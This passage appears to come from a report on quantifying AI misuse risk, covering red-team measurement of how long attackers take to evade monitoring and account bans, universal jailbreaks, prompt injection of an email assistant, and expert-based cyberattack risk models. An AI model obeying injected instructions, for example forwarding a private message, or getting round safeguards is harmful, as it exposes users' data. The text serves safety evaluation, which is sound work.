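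Their test design includes monitoring, which the Gemini evaluations left out. Red-teamers who behave suspiciously keep their accounts, but the developer tells them that it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A separate team works out how much time to add by trying to get around the identity checks for new accounts. The red-teamers receive a bonus for successful evasion and own no shares in the company, so they have no financial reason to go easy on the model.

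The safety case also covers the period after release, when someone may publish a universal jailbreak. In a simulation with example values, the risk crossed the developer's limit three months after such a jailbreak appeared. The hypothetical developer promises to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month, so it would have time to react.

That margin exists because the attackers in the simulation need months. It would not protect the email assistant, which can forward a private message seconds after it reads an injection. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast harms as an open question. The simulation also assumes that the new jailbreak does not change the number of attempts, which seems optimistic given how quickly the attack methods in Anthropic's threat reports spread to new groups.

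Nobody has validated this approach on a real product. Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs and say some of its assumptions are false, although they think a developer can choose cautious values. Developers could use one part of the approach now, the measurement of evasion time, because it does not require estimating the number of attackers.

### Expert estimates of every factor

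*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) also estimates the number of attackers. The research organisation SaferAI led the project, which modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, attempts per attacker per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. In all nine, the attackers use AI as a tool against someone else, but the factors are general, so a developer could use the same structure for attacks on its own product.

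The example that Murray and colleagues publish in full concerns ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies by criminal groups of about ten people. Before any help from AI, the yearly damage comes to

$$10 \times 200 \times 0.064 \times \$0.8\text{ million} \approx \$102\text{ million}.$$

The first two factors multiply to 2,000 attempts a year, by coincidence the same λ as in the email example.

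The figure of ten groups comes from a chain of estimates. The researchers started with 700 partners of ransomware developers and assumed that 200 were groups of the right size and skill. They kept the 40% that they thought attack companies of this size, then the 40% of those that both steal and encrypt data, and finally the 29% of the remainder that break in through software flaws. This left about ten groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. They estimated that each group makes 75 to 500 attempts a year, so the total could be anywhere from 75 to 20,000. Neither extreme is likely, but a reader who sees only the single figure of 2,000 can't tell how wide the range is.

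The 6.4% chance of success is also a product of probabilities, one for each step of the attack, given that the earlier steps succeeded. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, defines these steps, which include getting in, gaining more privileges and moving to other computers. Small errors in the same direction compound quickly. In a ten-step attack, estimating the chance of each step at 70% instead of 80% lowers the overall chance from 11% to 3%.

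To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The team told them which benchmark tasks an AI system could solve and asked them to estimate how its help would change each factor in the ransomware model. In a form of Delphi study, the experts gave a best guess and a range, discussed their reasons, and then revised their answers. For the other eight models, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five different experts.

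A program then drew thousands of combinations of values from the experts' ranges. It took all the values in each combination from a single expert, so that if an expert was pessimistic about every factor, the total would reflect that.

With the AI systems of October 2025, the estimated risk rose in seven of the nine models and fell in the other two, large-company ransomware and state espionage. Part of that fall is probably an artefact, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which removed some very high values from the average. The results are more than a year old and do not include the autonomous attack systems that threat researchers have found since.

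Murray and colleagues could compare the human and simulated experts only on the ransomware model. Their probability estimates differed by 6% on average. For quantities, such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. The two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The groups therefore disagreed most about the number and frequency of attacks, which red teaming cannot measure.

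Experts can agree on an estimate that is wrong, and nobody has yet compared these forecasts with later losses. The researchers did check whether the original ransomware figures were plausible. If every criminal in the business earned about as much as those in the model, ransom payments would total $600 million a year, not far from a published estimate of $813 million for 2024. This is somewhat reassuring, but errors in different factors could cancel out in the total. For example, the model implies about 13 successful attacks per group per year, while the researchers' own figures for the ransomware brand LockBit suggest 3 to 6 per partner. Some of those partners probably had fewer than ten people, which may explain part of the difference.

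The models assume that attackers can use all of an AI system's capabilities, so a better safeguard would not change the models' results. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards, and expect this factor to matter more as safeguards improve. Measurements of evasion time like those in the example safety case could supply this factor.

### The dispute over false precision

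One objection to all these models is that figures such as 63% or $102 million look like measurements but are mostly guesswork. If each of the three inputs in the email example could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the yearly probability could be anywhere from 4% to almost 100%. A reader who sees only the 63% may trust it more than a statement that the risk is considerable, though the statement arguably reflects what the developer knows more accurately.

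A company can also easily lower the estimate by changing an assumption that few outsiders could show was wrong. Suppose it releases products only if the estimated yearly probability of a successful attack is below 5%. Lowering its assumed λ from 2,000 attempts to 100 reduces the estimate from 63% to 4.9%, so the product passes.

Murray and colleagues partly accept this objection and advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They reply that experts can see where they disagree when numbers are published, which is much harder with words like "high" and "moderate". In their own study, for example, the largest disagreement was about the quantities rather than the probabilities. Clymer and colleagues argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none.

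A manager who approves the email assistant with a 5% injection success rate, without modelling attack likelihood, has still made a judgement about the other factors. She must believe that few people will try, that few attacks will reach the model, or that the harm will be small. She relies on that belief whether or not she writes it down, but her colleagues can correct it only if she does. For example, if she writes down 100 attempts a year, a colleague who handles abuse reports can point out that there were 300 last month.

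This is a good reason to state the estimates, but it does not make the final number reliable. The precision a developer needs depends on the decision. A developer comparing two defences against the same attackers hardly needs λ or *r*. If the attackers do not change their behaviour, a defence that cuts *q* from 5% to 0.5% prevents nine out of ten attacks that would have succeeded, whether there are 200 attempts a year or 20,000. Checking total risk against a fixed limit, as in the example safety case, requires much more precision because every factor has to be about right.

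Developers who compare the estimate with a fixed limit can choose cautious inputs, but the overestimates multiply. If each of three inputs is three times too high, the expected number of attacks is 27 times too high. Clymer and colleagues warn that such evaluations could "cry wolf" and burden companies needlessly. Staff who have seen several false alarms may also stop taking the model seriously.

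A developer can make its estimates harder to manipulate by fixing λ and *r* before it sees the red team's results, and by publishing the ranges and noting which inputs it measured and which it guessed. It can also compare the forecast with what happens. If the model predicts one successful attack a year and none occurs, that is weak evidence against the model, because even if the model is right, there is a 37% chance of a year without a success. If it predicts ten and none occurs, the model is almost certainly wrong, unless the developer failed to notice the attacks.
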